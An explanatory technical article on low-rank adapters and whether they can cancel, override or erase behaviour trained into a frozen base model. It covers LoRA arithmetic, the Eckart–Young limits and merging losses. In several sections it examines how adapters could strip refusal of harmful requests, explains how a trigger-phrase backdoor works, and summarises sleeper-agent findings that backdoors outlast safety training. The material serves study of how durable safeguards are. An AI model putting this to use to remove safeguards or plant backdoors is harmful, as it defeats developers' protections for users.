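# Low-rank adapters and whether they can remove behaviour trained into a frozen base model

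## What happens when an adapter is mounted on a frozen model

A low-rank adapter is a small add-on that changes how a large language model behaves without altering the model's own numerical weights. People use adapters to give one model many specialities, such as a legal vocabulary or a company's tone of voice, for a small fraction of the cost of retraining. The underlying base model usually has other behaviour already trained into it. For instance, its developer may have taught it to decline requests for help with building weapons, and would like it to keep declining them whatever adapter somebody attaches later. Whether it will can be partly worked out with simple arithmetic.

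A language model turns text into lists of numbers (vectors) and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a table of numbers, and multiplying it by a vector x gives a new vector Wx. In a mid-sized model, a typical weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Training sets the numbers in these matrices. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix.

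Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of graphics-card memory per billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 GB. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete second model to store.

### The LoRA formula

The cheaper method came from Microsoft. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W alone and training two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. In the usual notation the adapted matrix is

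W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is the adapter's rank, a small number such as 16. A maps the incoming vector from k numbers to r, and B maps those r numbers to d. Training changes only A and B. The term (α/r)BA is the adapter's delta, the change it adds to W.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is therefore zero, and a model with an untrained adapter gives exactly the same answers as the base model. Any later difference in its answers comes from the adapter's training data.

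The factor α/r scales the product of B and A, where r is the rank and α is a number chosen by whoever trains the adapter. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, used α = 32 and found that dividing by r makes the best learning rate nearly independent of rank. Hugging Face, which hosts public models and adapters, also maintains an adapter library called PEFT. The *PEFT documentation* describes a variant that divides α by the square root of r instead. With α = 32 and r = 16, the ordinary factor is 2 and the variant's is 8, so two files with identical A and B can hold deltas that differ fourfold in size. Measuring an adapter therefore requires its settings as well as its matrices.

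A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096) together hold 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 on two types of matrix. A hundred adapted versions sharing one base model then took 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

Whoever trains an adapter chooses which of the model's matrices to adapt. Each block of a language model has attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward (or MLP) matrices, which process each position separately and hold most of the parameters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward-only adapters at rank 128, although the two had almost the same number of parameters. Practice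 has also moved away from attention-only adapters. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters for seven popular base models and found that 75.4% adapt all seven linear matrices of a block, while 9.5% adapt only two of the attention matrices. The median rank was 16, and only 2.1% had a rank above 128. For base models with 8 billion parameters, the median file was 160 MiB, usually in 32-bit numbers, which is about 42 million parameters, or half a percent of the model.

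The typical adapter has a low rank, but it is attached to nearly every kind of matrix in which earlier training could have put a behaviour. Thinking Machines found that, despite their small size, adapters on all layers learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score on each answer, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Adapters fell behind when the dataset exceeded their capacity.

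Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a setting for fully training selected layers alongside the adapter. A file made this way contains more than low-rank deltas, and the adapter's stated rank does not limit the changes to those layers.

### Rank, singular values and the spectral norm

Rank counts the directions in which a matrix can act. It is a different thing from how hard the matrix acts in any of them, and a small example keeps the two apart:

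```
4  0  0
0  1  0
0  0  0
```

This matrix multiplies the first coordinate of a vector by 4, leaves the second unchanged and sets the third to 0. Its outputs span two dimensions, so its rank is 2. The stretch factors 4, 1 and 0 are its singular values. The largest, 4, is the spectral norm, which is the greatest length the matrix can give an input of length 1. Other inputs of length 1 are stretched less. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (2.4, 0.8, 0), which has a length of about 2.5. Many papers also report the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √17, or about 4.1.

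Real weight matrices are not diagonal, but after the right rotations they can be described in the same way as the small matrix above. Singular value decomposition factors any matrix M into UΣVᵀ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) explains U and Vᵀ as rotations and Σ as a scaling along fixed axes between them. The scaling factors in Σ are called the singular values.

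An adapter's delta has rank r at most, because the adapter compresses every input to r numbers before producing its output. This limits how much of an earlier delta it can subtract exactly, but not how strong its own delta can be. A rank-1 adapter can have a spectral norm of 0.01 or 100, depending on its training and α. The adapted matrix W′ generally keeps a high rank, since W still has all its own directions.

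### Why frozen weights do not freeze the behaviour

With an adapter mounted, a layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The frozen matrix and the adapter both receive the same input x, and the layer adds their outputs coordinate by coordinate. The next layer receives only the sum. If the frozen matrix produces (3, 1) and the adapter produces (−3, 2), the next layer receives (0, 3), which doesn't show that the frozen matrix produced a 3. If that 3 steered the model towards refusing, the adapter has cancelled that effect without changing any of the base model's weights.

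An adapter's effect accumulates across layers. It changes the vector passed to the next layer, so that layer's frozen matrix produces a different output even if it has no adapter itself. After thirty layers, the frozen weights may produce outputs quite unlike those they produce in the bare model.

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that, under mild conditions, adapters can turn any frozen Transformer (the design behind today's language models) into any other of the same size if their rank is half the embedding size, which is the length of the vectors passed between layers. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that means rank 2,048, whereas the median rank among public adapters is 16. The theorem shows that suitable adapters exist, but not that training on any particular data would find them. Even so, it means that freezing the weights does not by itself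 protect an installed behaviour. If the behaviour is to last, it must be protected by the adapter's low rank or small size, or by training data that doesn't discourage it.

### Mounting, merging and detaching

Mounting keeps the two terms of the sum separate. The base matrix stays unchanged in memory, and the program computes the adapter's contribution alongside it for every piece of text. This slows the model somewhat. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 5.6% more delay in reading a prompt and 24% more in generating the answer, though only in one run of one configuration.

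Merging an adapter means computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the base because there is no separate adapter computation. The mounted and merged versions are mathematically the same function, but on real hardware they often differ because the computer rounds each merged weight to the nearest value it can store.

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured how much of an adapter's delta, the change it makes to the weights, is lost when it is merged into a 120-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5. The base was in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Rounding erases any change smaller than about half the gap between neighbouring values, and the median change in their adapter was 1.5% of a gap. Only 2.6% of the entries changed by enough to survive. About a third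 of the delta remained, measured by Frobenius norm, and its direction was rather different from that of the trained delta (a cosine similarity of about 0.26, where 1 would mean the same direction). When they merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's compressed release of the model, which stores weights in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, 93% of the delta was lost. They had deliberately kept this adapter small, and larger deltas survive better.

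Merging can also damage larger deltas when the base is coarsely quantized. When Li, Wang and colleagues merged an adapter into a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in the obvious way, accuracy at classifying bank customers' queries dropped from 93.0% to 55.6%. Even in BF16, merging slightly changes the behaviour of ordinary adapters. The experiments in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) followed a rule, set in advance, that merged results would stand only if the merged and mounted versions gave the same answer on at least 99% of test prompts and their main measured rates differed by no more than two percentage points. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and only 3 of the 51 trained models passed.

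Rounding may discard part of an adapter that would have removed an installed safeguard, or part of one made to strengthen it. A test of the mounted version does not show how the merged version will act, so testing should be done on the version that will run.

Detaching a mounted adapter is easy by comparison, because the program only has to stop adding the second term. W never changed, so it needs no repair. Hugging Face provides one command that disables every attached adapter and leaves the plain base model running, and another that deletes an adapter. The deployment in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) keeps a single read-only copy of the base and stores each adapter beside it as a separate 42 MB file.

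Undoing a merge may not restore every weight exactly. Hu and colleagues suggested recovering W by subtracting BA, and the PEFT library has a command for this. But the gaps between storable numbers widen as the numbers grow, so a weight that the merge pushed into a coarser range can come back slightly off. PEFT's other merging command discards A and B afterwards, which leaves nothing to subtract. The reliable way to reverse a merge is to restore a saved copy of the original weights.

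To return to the base model in the middle of a conversation, the operator has to detach the adapter and take the small extra step of discarding the intermediate results the server has stored. The server keeps these results to avoid recomputing them for each new word, but Kliukovkin points out that results computed under one adapter are in general invalid under another. Text the adapted model has already written also remains in the conversation as input to the base model.

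Many adapters can share one base model because mounting an adapter doesn't change the base. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the server batches requests, does the compute-heavy base multiplication for the whole batch together, and then adds the output of each request's own adapter. In Hugging Face's example, one batch contains English, French and German sentences, with one adapter for the French, another for the German, and the base model alone for the English. Widely used open-source servers such as vLLM and SGLang can load and unload adapters while running. Kliukovkin surveyed 62 research systems, ten of which had run experiments with 1,000 or more adapters. Among the systems that gave a figure for their main experiment, the median was 20 adapters.

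When a server runs different adapters on the same frozen base weights, two people can be talking to it at the same moment and only one of them gets a model that refuses a dangerous request. Whether the installed behaviour is still present depends on both the base and the adapter mounted on it, which is why control over what gets mounted matters so much.

When two adapters are mounted on the same matrix, their deltas add. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) constructs an exact weighted mixture by stacking the A matrices on top of one another and placing the weighted B matrices side by side, which gives a single adapter whose rank is the sum of the original ranks. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately gives a different result, because each B then also multiplies the other adapters' A matrices. Four rank-16 adapters together can therefore do whatever one rank-64 adapter can, so a limit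 derived for rank 16 does not apply to the combination.

### Override, cancellation and erasure

"The adapter removed the behaviour" can mean three things, with different consequences. Suppose the base matrix is W = P + D, where P is the matrix before the behaviour was installed and D is the delta that installed it.

An adapter *cancels* the behaviour if it subtracts D. If the subtraction is exact, (α/r)BA = −D and the layer computes Px again, as it did before the behaviour was installed. An adapter *overrides* the behaviour if it leaves D's contribution in place and adds something that outweighs it. *Erasure* would mean removing the information in D from the stored weights.

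A toy example shows why the first two are worth separating. Suppose a model scores complying and refusing for each request, and does whichever scores higher. Complying always scores 2. Refusing scores 1 plus D's contribution, which is 4 for a mildly dangerous request and 7 for a very dangerous one. The model therefore refuses both requests, by 5 to 2 and 8 to 2. With an adapter that adds 4 to the score for complying, the model answers the mild request, 6 to 5, but still refuses the very dangerous one, 8 to 6. With an adapter that subtracts D instead, refusing scores only 1 for either request, so the model complies with both.

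Testing only mild requests would not distinguish an adapter that overrides the old behaviour from one that fully cancels it. Override can fail on inputs where the old behaviour is stronger than any in the test set, whereas full cancellation holds for every input because it depends only on the matrices. Many adapters will partly override the old behaviour and partly cancel it.

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared weight matrices before and after training. Adapters tended to add strong new directions unlike any of the prominent or minor ones in the original matrix, which they named intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning mostly made slight changes to existing directions. Adding a strong new direction seems more like overriding behaviour than subtracting it, so overriding may be more usual. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the adapters studied were trained for coding, mathematics,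 chat and text classification, not to remove anything.

A mounted adapter cannot erase the trained behaviour. Even if it cancels D completely, W is still P + D, and detaching the adapter brings the behaviour back in full. This is reassuring for an owner worried about safeguards, since an adapter can damage them only while it is attached. But an owner who wants to remove a hidden fault needs more than a mounted adapter, because anyone who runs the base without it gets the fault back. Merging a perfectly cancelling adapter comes closer to erasure, because the merged copy then holds only P, up to rounding. Merging an adapter that overrides the behaviour does not, because the merged weights still include D.

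### Refusals and backdoors

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of trained-in behaviour. The first is refusal of harmful requests. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing. A huge variety of inputs can trigger refusal, and they share no single cue.

The second is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a model is trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user. If a user asks the trained model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima, but it answers Quito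 when the trigger phrase comes before the question.

Backdoors are usually a form of attack, but they are useful for studying durability because the experimenter knows exactly which behaviour was trained in and can trigger it at will. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the "sleeper agents" work of Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. In some cases, training against the bad behaviour taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

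The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the unwanted behaviour appears. For a backdoor, *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) inserts the trigger into an ordinary input x to get τ(x), and counts a success if the model's output for τ(x) equals the output that the attacker specified for x. If 190 of 200 triggered questions get the wrong answer that the user suggested, the attack success rate is 95%. Researchers also report clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, which was about 88% for the capital-city models. When the attack aims to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any response to such a request other than a refusal as a success.

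A change in attack success rate therefore has opposite meanings in the two literatures. If an adapter lowers a backdoor's attack success rate from 95% to 5%, the installed behaviour has gone. For harmful requests, the installed behaviour is refusal, so it has gone if the rate rises from 5% to 95%.

Under both versions, a model that an adapter has reduced to gibberish looks like a successful removal, because it produces neither the backdoor's target answer nor a refusal. A removal should therefore count only if the model's loss of general ability stays within a stated capability limit, the largest loss that the tester decided beforehand to accept.

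## Working out what an adapter of a given rank can cancel

Suppose training installed a behaviour by adding a delta D to one weight matrix, and someone then adds an adapter of rank r to that matrix. If r is at least the rank of D, the adapter can equal −D exactly and undo the whole change. If r is smaller, part of D must remain, and the Eckart–Young theorem (1936) gives the smallest possible remainder.

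### The best possible cancellation in one layer

An adapter adds its delta, X = (α/r)BA, to the installed change D, leaving D + X. The singular values of D, from largest to smallest, are σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the smallest spectral norm D + X can have when X has rank at most r is σᵣ₊₁. An adapter reaches this minimum by subtracting the r largest singular components of D. This also minimises the Frobenius norm, whose square is then the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

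Take this delta:

```
4  0  0
0  2  0
0  0  1
```

Its squared Frobenius norm is 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. Since the matrix is diagonal, the best adapters are diagonal too:

| Adapter rank | Diagonal of the best adapter | Spectral norm left | Squared Frobenius norm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no adapter | 4 | 21 of 21 |
| 1 | −4, 0, 0 | 2 | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| 2 | −4, −2, 0 | 1 | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| 3 | −4, −2, −1 | 0 | nothing |

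No rank-1 adapter can reduce the error below 2. A rank-1 matrix sends a plane of inputs to zero. The first two coordinate axes also span a plane, and two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line. The adapter contributes nothing for inputs on that line, while D stretches them by at least 2. The same argument works for matrices of any size. An adapter of rank r must send to zero some nonzero combination of the r + 1 directions that D stretches most.

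Size is a separate limit. To subtract the first direction completely, the adapter needs a spectral norm of 4. An adapter with a spectral norm of 1 leaves at least 3, whatever its rank, because D stretches the first axis by 4 and the adapter can take off no more than 1. (This is also where attempts to predict which backdoors survive ordinary adapters begin.)

### Full fine-tuning leaves too many directions to subtract

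If the behaviour's owner installed it by merging a rank-16 adapter, D has rank 16 at most and another rank-16 adapter can cancel it exactly, up to rounding. Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of D in this way. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned two small models on 10,000 instruction examples and computed the singular values of the resulting deltas. In one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction held on average 4.2% of a delta's squared Frobenius norm, and reaching 90% took 54% of the directions. For random matrices of the same shape, the figures were 0.6% and 72%. Real deltas therefore have a few strong directions and many weak ones. Altaf found the same general pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters.

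These figures give an upper limit on how much an adapter can cancel exactly. If the strongest direction holds 4.2% of the squared norm, sixteen directions can hold at most 16 × 4.2%, or 67%, of it. The best possible rank-16 adapter would therefore leave about a third in place on average, and probably a good deal more, since each direction is weaker than the one before.

The size of what remains is a poor guide to what the model will do, so we can't conclude that a third of the *behaviour* remains. Altaf took the delta that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into a chat assistant, kept its singular values, and randomised their directions. The scrambled delta was therefore the same size as the real one, but adding it to the base model cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to 5.8%, whereas the model with the real delta scored 64.5%.

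### Cancelling D only on the inputs that occur

An adapter rarely has to cancel D for every conceivable input. It only has to do so for the inputs that reach the layer when the behaviour would appear. Suppose those inputs all lie in a space of r dimensions, and let Π be the projector onto that space, the matrix that leaves vectors inside it unchanged and sends vectors at right angles to it to zero. (P is already in use for the weight matrix before the behaviour went in, with W = P + D.) Now choose the adapter X = −DΠ. For any relevant input x, Πx = x, so

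(W − DΠ)x = Px + Dx − Dx = Px

and the layer computes exactly what it did before the behaviour was installed. The rank of DΠ is at most r, because Π passes on only r dimensions. D itself may have a rank in the thousands.

To see this with numbers, keep the same D and suppose that every relevant input is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). The projector onto that line has 1/3 in every position, and the adapter −DΠ is

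```
−4/3  −4/3  −4/3
−2/3  −2/3  −2/3
−1/3  −1/3  −1/3
```

All three columns of −DΠ are the same, so its rank is 1. As an adapter, A is the row (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and B is the column (−4, −2, −1), with α/r set to 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), D contributes (4, 2, 1) and the adapter contributes (−4, −2, −1), so they cancel exactly. The rank-1 Eckart–Young adapter would have left (0, 2, 1), about half the length of D's contribution. Over all inputs, however, the Eckart–Young adapter leaves less of D. It leaves 5 of the 21 units of squared norm and a spectral norm of 2, while −DΠ leaves 14 units and a spectral norm of about 3.4.

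The adapter still cancels most of D's contribution when the input is close to (1, 1, 1). For the input (1.1, 1, 0.9), it leaves (0.4, 0, −0.1), about 8% of the length of D's contribution. But the input (1, −1, 0) is at right angles to (1, 1, 1), so the adapter does nothing and D contributes its full (4, −2, 0). Someone who tested only inputs near (1, 1, 1) would wrongly conclude that the behaviour had been removed.

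Real inputs are large in some directions and small, but not zero, in others. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. The average squared length of what remains is then the squared Frobenius norm of (D + X)Σ^½, so Eckart–Young should be applied to DΣ^½ instead of D. Suppose the three coordinates of the input vary independently around zero, with root-mean-square sizes of 0, 1 and 3. For the example D, the weighted matrix has 0, 2 and 3 on its diagonal. The best rank-1 adapter now subtracts the third direction, which is the weakest in D, and reduces the average squared length from 13 to 4. Subtracting the first direction, the strongest in D, would achieve nothing, because that coordinate is zero in every input.

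*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) works out a version of this for attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words it uses. The paper bounds how closely a rank-r adapter can reproduce a given change in attention, after weighting the change by the task's inputs. The adapter doesn't always have to match the attention scores exactly, because attention turns them into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and very large scores saturate, so further error in them has little effect. For some constructed examples, the paper proves that an adapter can match the attention pattern as closely as one likes at a lower rank than it would need to match the scores.

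The bounds are rather loose for practical calculations. With illustrative values, the constants in the upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of about 20,000. The bounds also extend only as far as the attention probabilities, and later layers may amplify or remove an error there.

### Cancelling only the outputs that matter

The argument also works from the other end of the matrix. Here is a delta that responds to all three input coordinates but writes only to the first output coordinate:

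```
4  2  1
0  0  0
0  0  0
```

If every output of the weight change D is a multiple of (1, 0, 0), then D has rank 1, and a single rank-1 adapter can cancel it for every input. D may also write in many directions while the later layers use only one of them, the unit vector v, to produce the behaviour. The rank-1 adapter −vvᵀD then removes the part of D's output along v for every input. The rest of D remains but doesn't affect the behaviour.

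The rank needed is therefore at most the number of input dimensions that matter or the number of output dimensions that matter, whichever is smaller. This is bad news for anyone who wants refusal to be hard to remove. Even though refused requests vary widely, a low-rank adapter could cancel refusal if their effects all passed through a few output directions, and there is evidence, discussed below, that they largely do. For a backdoor, the input side looks more promising for removal. If the trigger phrase pushes the layer's input in a characteristic direction, an adapter that cancels D along that direction could have a very low rank. Finding the direction is much harder for someone who doesn't know the trigger and has no examples of it.

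### How many directions carry a trained behaviour

Several experiments have cut trained deltas down to their strongest directions to see how much of the training's effect survives. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fully fine-tuned three models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on classification tasks. They could usually discard the weakest 80% to 95% of the directions in each delta and lose less than two percentage points of accuracy. In one task, they kept only the weakest directions, which is the same as subtracting the strongest ones, and accuracy collapsed.

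That suggests a low-rank adapter could do a lot of damage to an installed skill by subtracting its strongest directions, although 5% of the directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is 205, far above the rank of a typical adapter. Sun and Troitskii also found that discarding the weak directions made the models rely less on misleading shortcuts, such as treating any mention of a minority group as a sign of a toxic comment. The gap in accuracy between the groups they compared fell by 23% to 68%. They suggest that the shortcuts are stored in the delta's weak directions, though they accept that discarding these may simply have moved the model partway back to its base. If they are right, an adapter could cancel the main thing a model learned but leave some of the side effects.

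How the model was trained seems to matter a great deal. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. The experimenters kept the strongest 1% of the delta's directions and scaled them up to restore its original norm. The model then showed 115% and 120% of its original gains on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The same treatment substantially damaged a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. For reinforcement learning, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a harsher test that keeps a single direction per matrix, rescaled in the same way. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that models cut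 down like this reason almost as well as those with the full delta.

The experiments show that one strong direction is enough to produce these gains, but only after rescaling has made it stronger than it was in D. They don't establish that a rank-1 adapter could switch the gains off. If the other directions can also produce the gains, subtracting the first will not remove them.

The rank of D is also not a fixed property of the behaviour. *Behemoth* (2026) describes editing a small model trained only on synthetic data, whose matrices had a full rank of 256. After full fine-tuning for a single edit, fewer than 40 directions captured 95% of the change in a matrix. When training could alter fewer blocks of the model, the count fell, in some cases tenfold, and the edits worked about as well. *Behemoth* concludes that the measured rank of a full fine-tuning delta is not a helpful guide to the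 rank an adapter needs. An adapter would need that rank to cancel the delta exactly, but it can often get the same result without exact cancellation.

### Adapters in several layers

So far the adapter has had only one matrix to work with. Most adapters change many, and the ranks can add up. Zeng and Lee proved this first for a simplified network in which each layer only multiplies by a matrix. Let the frozen layers be W₁ to W_L, so that the whole network computes the product W_L⋯W₁, and let E be the difference between the product one wants and the product one has. If every layer gets an adapter of rank R, the smallest spectral error they can achieve is

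σ_{RL+1}(E)

With one layer this is the Eckart–Young result. With L layers, the adapters together act like a single adapter of rank R × L.

Suppose the first of two layers is a diagonal matrix with entries 5, 3 and 2, and the second is the identity matrix. Before the behaviour was installed, the first layer was also the identity, so D is again the diagonal matrix with entries 4, 2 and 1. A rank-1 adapter on the first layer can change the 5 to 1, leaving an error of 2. A rank-1 adapter on the second layer can then change its middle entry from 1 to 1/3, which turns the remaining 3 into 1. Together the two layers now multiply the three coordinates by 1, 1 and 2, so the error is 1, as the formula predicts. The second layer's adapter helped cancel the installed behaviour even though that layer never contained any of it. An estimate of how safe a behaviour is from removal should therefore count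 the adapters on all layers, including those that the original training did not change.

The lemma assumes that the frozen matrices are invertible, as are certain intermediate matrices that combine their product with low-rank pieces of E. The proof needs this because it solves for each adapter by inverting the matrices that come before and after it. If a frozen layer sends some direction to zero, no adapter in a later layer can recover it. Zeng and Lee call the assumption mild because matrices with independently drawn random entries satisfy it with probability 1.

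Real networks also apply a non-linear step between multiplications. Zeng and Lee studied fully connected networks with the ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers by zero. They split the frozen network into groups of M consecutive layers and used each group to imitate one layer of the target. Each target layer differs from the product of its group by some matrix, and an exact match exists if the adapter rank R is at least the highest rank among these matrices divided by M. A frozen network four times as deep as its target can therefore match it with a quarter of that rank. For random networks, a rank equal to the network's width divided by M is enough.

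Removing an installed behaviour doesn't lower the required rank in this way. The target is the same network before the behaviour was trained in, so the two have equal depth and M is 1. The theorem guarantees an exact match only if the adapter's rank is at least that of the highest-rank delta in any layer. After full fine-tuning, that rank usually equals the full width of the network.

This rank is sufficient but may not be necessary. Zeng and Lee tested networks of width 16 in which the frozen network was twice as deep as the target, so the rank given by the theorem was 8. At lower ranks, adapters found by ordinary training came closer to the target than those built according to the proof. Zeng and Lee suspect their construction is wasteful because it forces the two networks to match at intermediate steps as well as at the end.

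For Transformers, the worst-case required rank is half the embedding size. This reflects the same addition of ranks, since attention multiplies some of its matrices in pairs and each matrix can have an adapter. The required rank is lower if the two models are similar enough to begin with. The theorem requires adapters mainly on the attention matrices, but it also allows changes to the bias vectors (numbers that a layer adds after multiplying), which the formula W + (α/r)BA doesn't include. It also leaves out skip connections, the paths that carry a block's input around it and add it to the output, though nearly every modern language model has them. Zeng and Lee left to future work the question of how large the error is when the rank is below the requirement. Their result therefore doesn't establish whether a rank-16 adapter on a Transformer can cancel the behaviour.

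### An adapter can exist without training finding it

All of these theorems concern whether a suitable adapter exists, not whether training will find it. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) points out that Zeng and Lee's error bounds do not involve any particular training algorithm. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that their result covers what an adapter can express, but not how many examples it would take to learn it.

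Some evidence suggests that training makes poor use of the available rank. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters on two sizes of RoBERTa, an older language model, at ranks from 1 to the full width of a layer. They measured stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It is close to 1 when one direction dominates and equals the ordinary rank when all directions are equally strong. As the allowed rank increased, the stable rank of the trained adapters grew far more slowly. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different measure, and the unused share was often largest in the last few layers.

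However, an adapter with a low stable rank can still cancel well. The adapter that perfectly cancels the example D has −4, −2 and −1 on its diagonal. Its stable rank is 21/16, or about 1.3, but it needs rank 3 to cancel all of D. It is safer to conclude that a rank-64 adapter doesn't necessarily do four times as much as a rank-16 one.

An ordinary task adapter may have ample rank to cancel an installed behaviour but never come close to doing so, because nothing in its training data rewards cancelling it. An adapter trained specifically to remove the behaviour does receive that reward. The theorems place the same limits on both adapters, so they cannot be distinguished by rank alone.

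### How much an adapter can learn

Another way to estimate an adapter's power is to measure how much information it can absorb. Thinking Machines trained adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using one dataset of instructions and another of worked reasoning, and tried a range of learning rates for each. Lower-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning sooner. After falling behind, they kept learning, but less efficiently.

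The choice of layers mattered as well as the rank. Adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone did as well as adapters on both the feed-forward and attention matrices. Attention-only adapters lagged even on a small dataset, so limited capacity can't fully explain the gap. Limiting adapters to attention may therefore make some behaviours harder to change, although the finding concerns how fast adapters learned ordinary tasks. Zeng and Lee's theorem shows that attention adapters of sufficient rank can in principle do nearly everything.

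Thinking Machines count bits to explain why a rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning. Each answer is scored only as right or wrong, so the model learns about one bit from it. Their run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. If each can store 2 bits, a figure they take from earlier work, the adapter has room for 6 million bits, nearly twenty times what the training could supply. They note that the one-bit estimate is an upper bound and may apply only to the family of algorithms they used.

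Supervised training supplies much more information. Language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token (a word or piece of a word) on their training data, which gives a rough upper limit on the information needed to memorise it. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens come to about 5 million bits, which would just about fit in the rank-1 adapter. A billion tokens would need around 500 million parameters, or roughly rank 180 on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Learning a general skill from the data takes less capacity than memorising it, but Thinking Machines say nobody yet knows how to calculate how much less.

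Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, have since measured the storage directly. They trained adapters on random token sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memory. On a very small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. At about equal parameter counts, adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored 1.5 times as much as those on attention in the small model, and more than four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. By their estimate, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at least 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. That would be enough for about three million random eight-digit numbers.

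An adapter can change a model's behaviour with very few trained numbers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces an adapter whose few trained numbers control fixed matrices throughout the model. With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and Morris and colleagues found that it needed an adapter 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

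They also mention that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. If so, the 13 numbers probably brought out an ability the model already had. That makes the result less impressive as an example of learning mathematics, but more relevant to installed behaviours. A model trained to refuse can usually still write the answer, so an adapter that stops it refusing only has to change which of two existing responses it gives. Even a rank-1 adapter has far more capacity than that should require, so it would be unwise to rely on limited capacity to protect refusals.

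Reinforcement learning has a limit of its own. Tan and colleagues hid short secret codes in the training data and trained the same kind of adapter with either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. The adapter stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes under supervised learning but none of it under reinforcement learning, because the model hardly ever guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded. By the same reasoning, an adapter trained on rewards alone would struggle to bring back a response that the base model almost never gives, however much capacity the adapter had.

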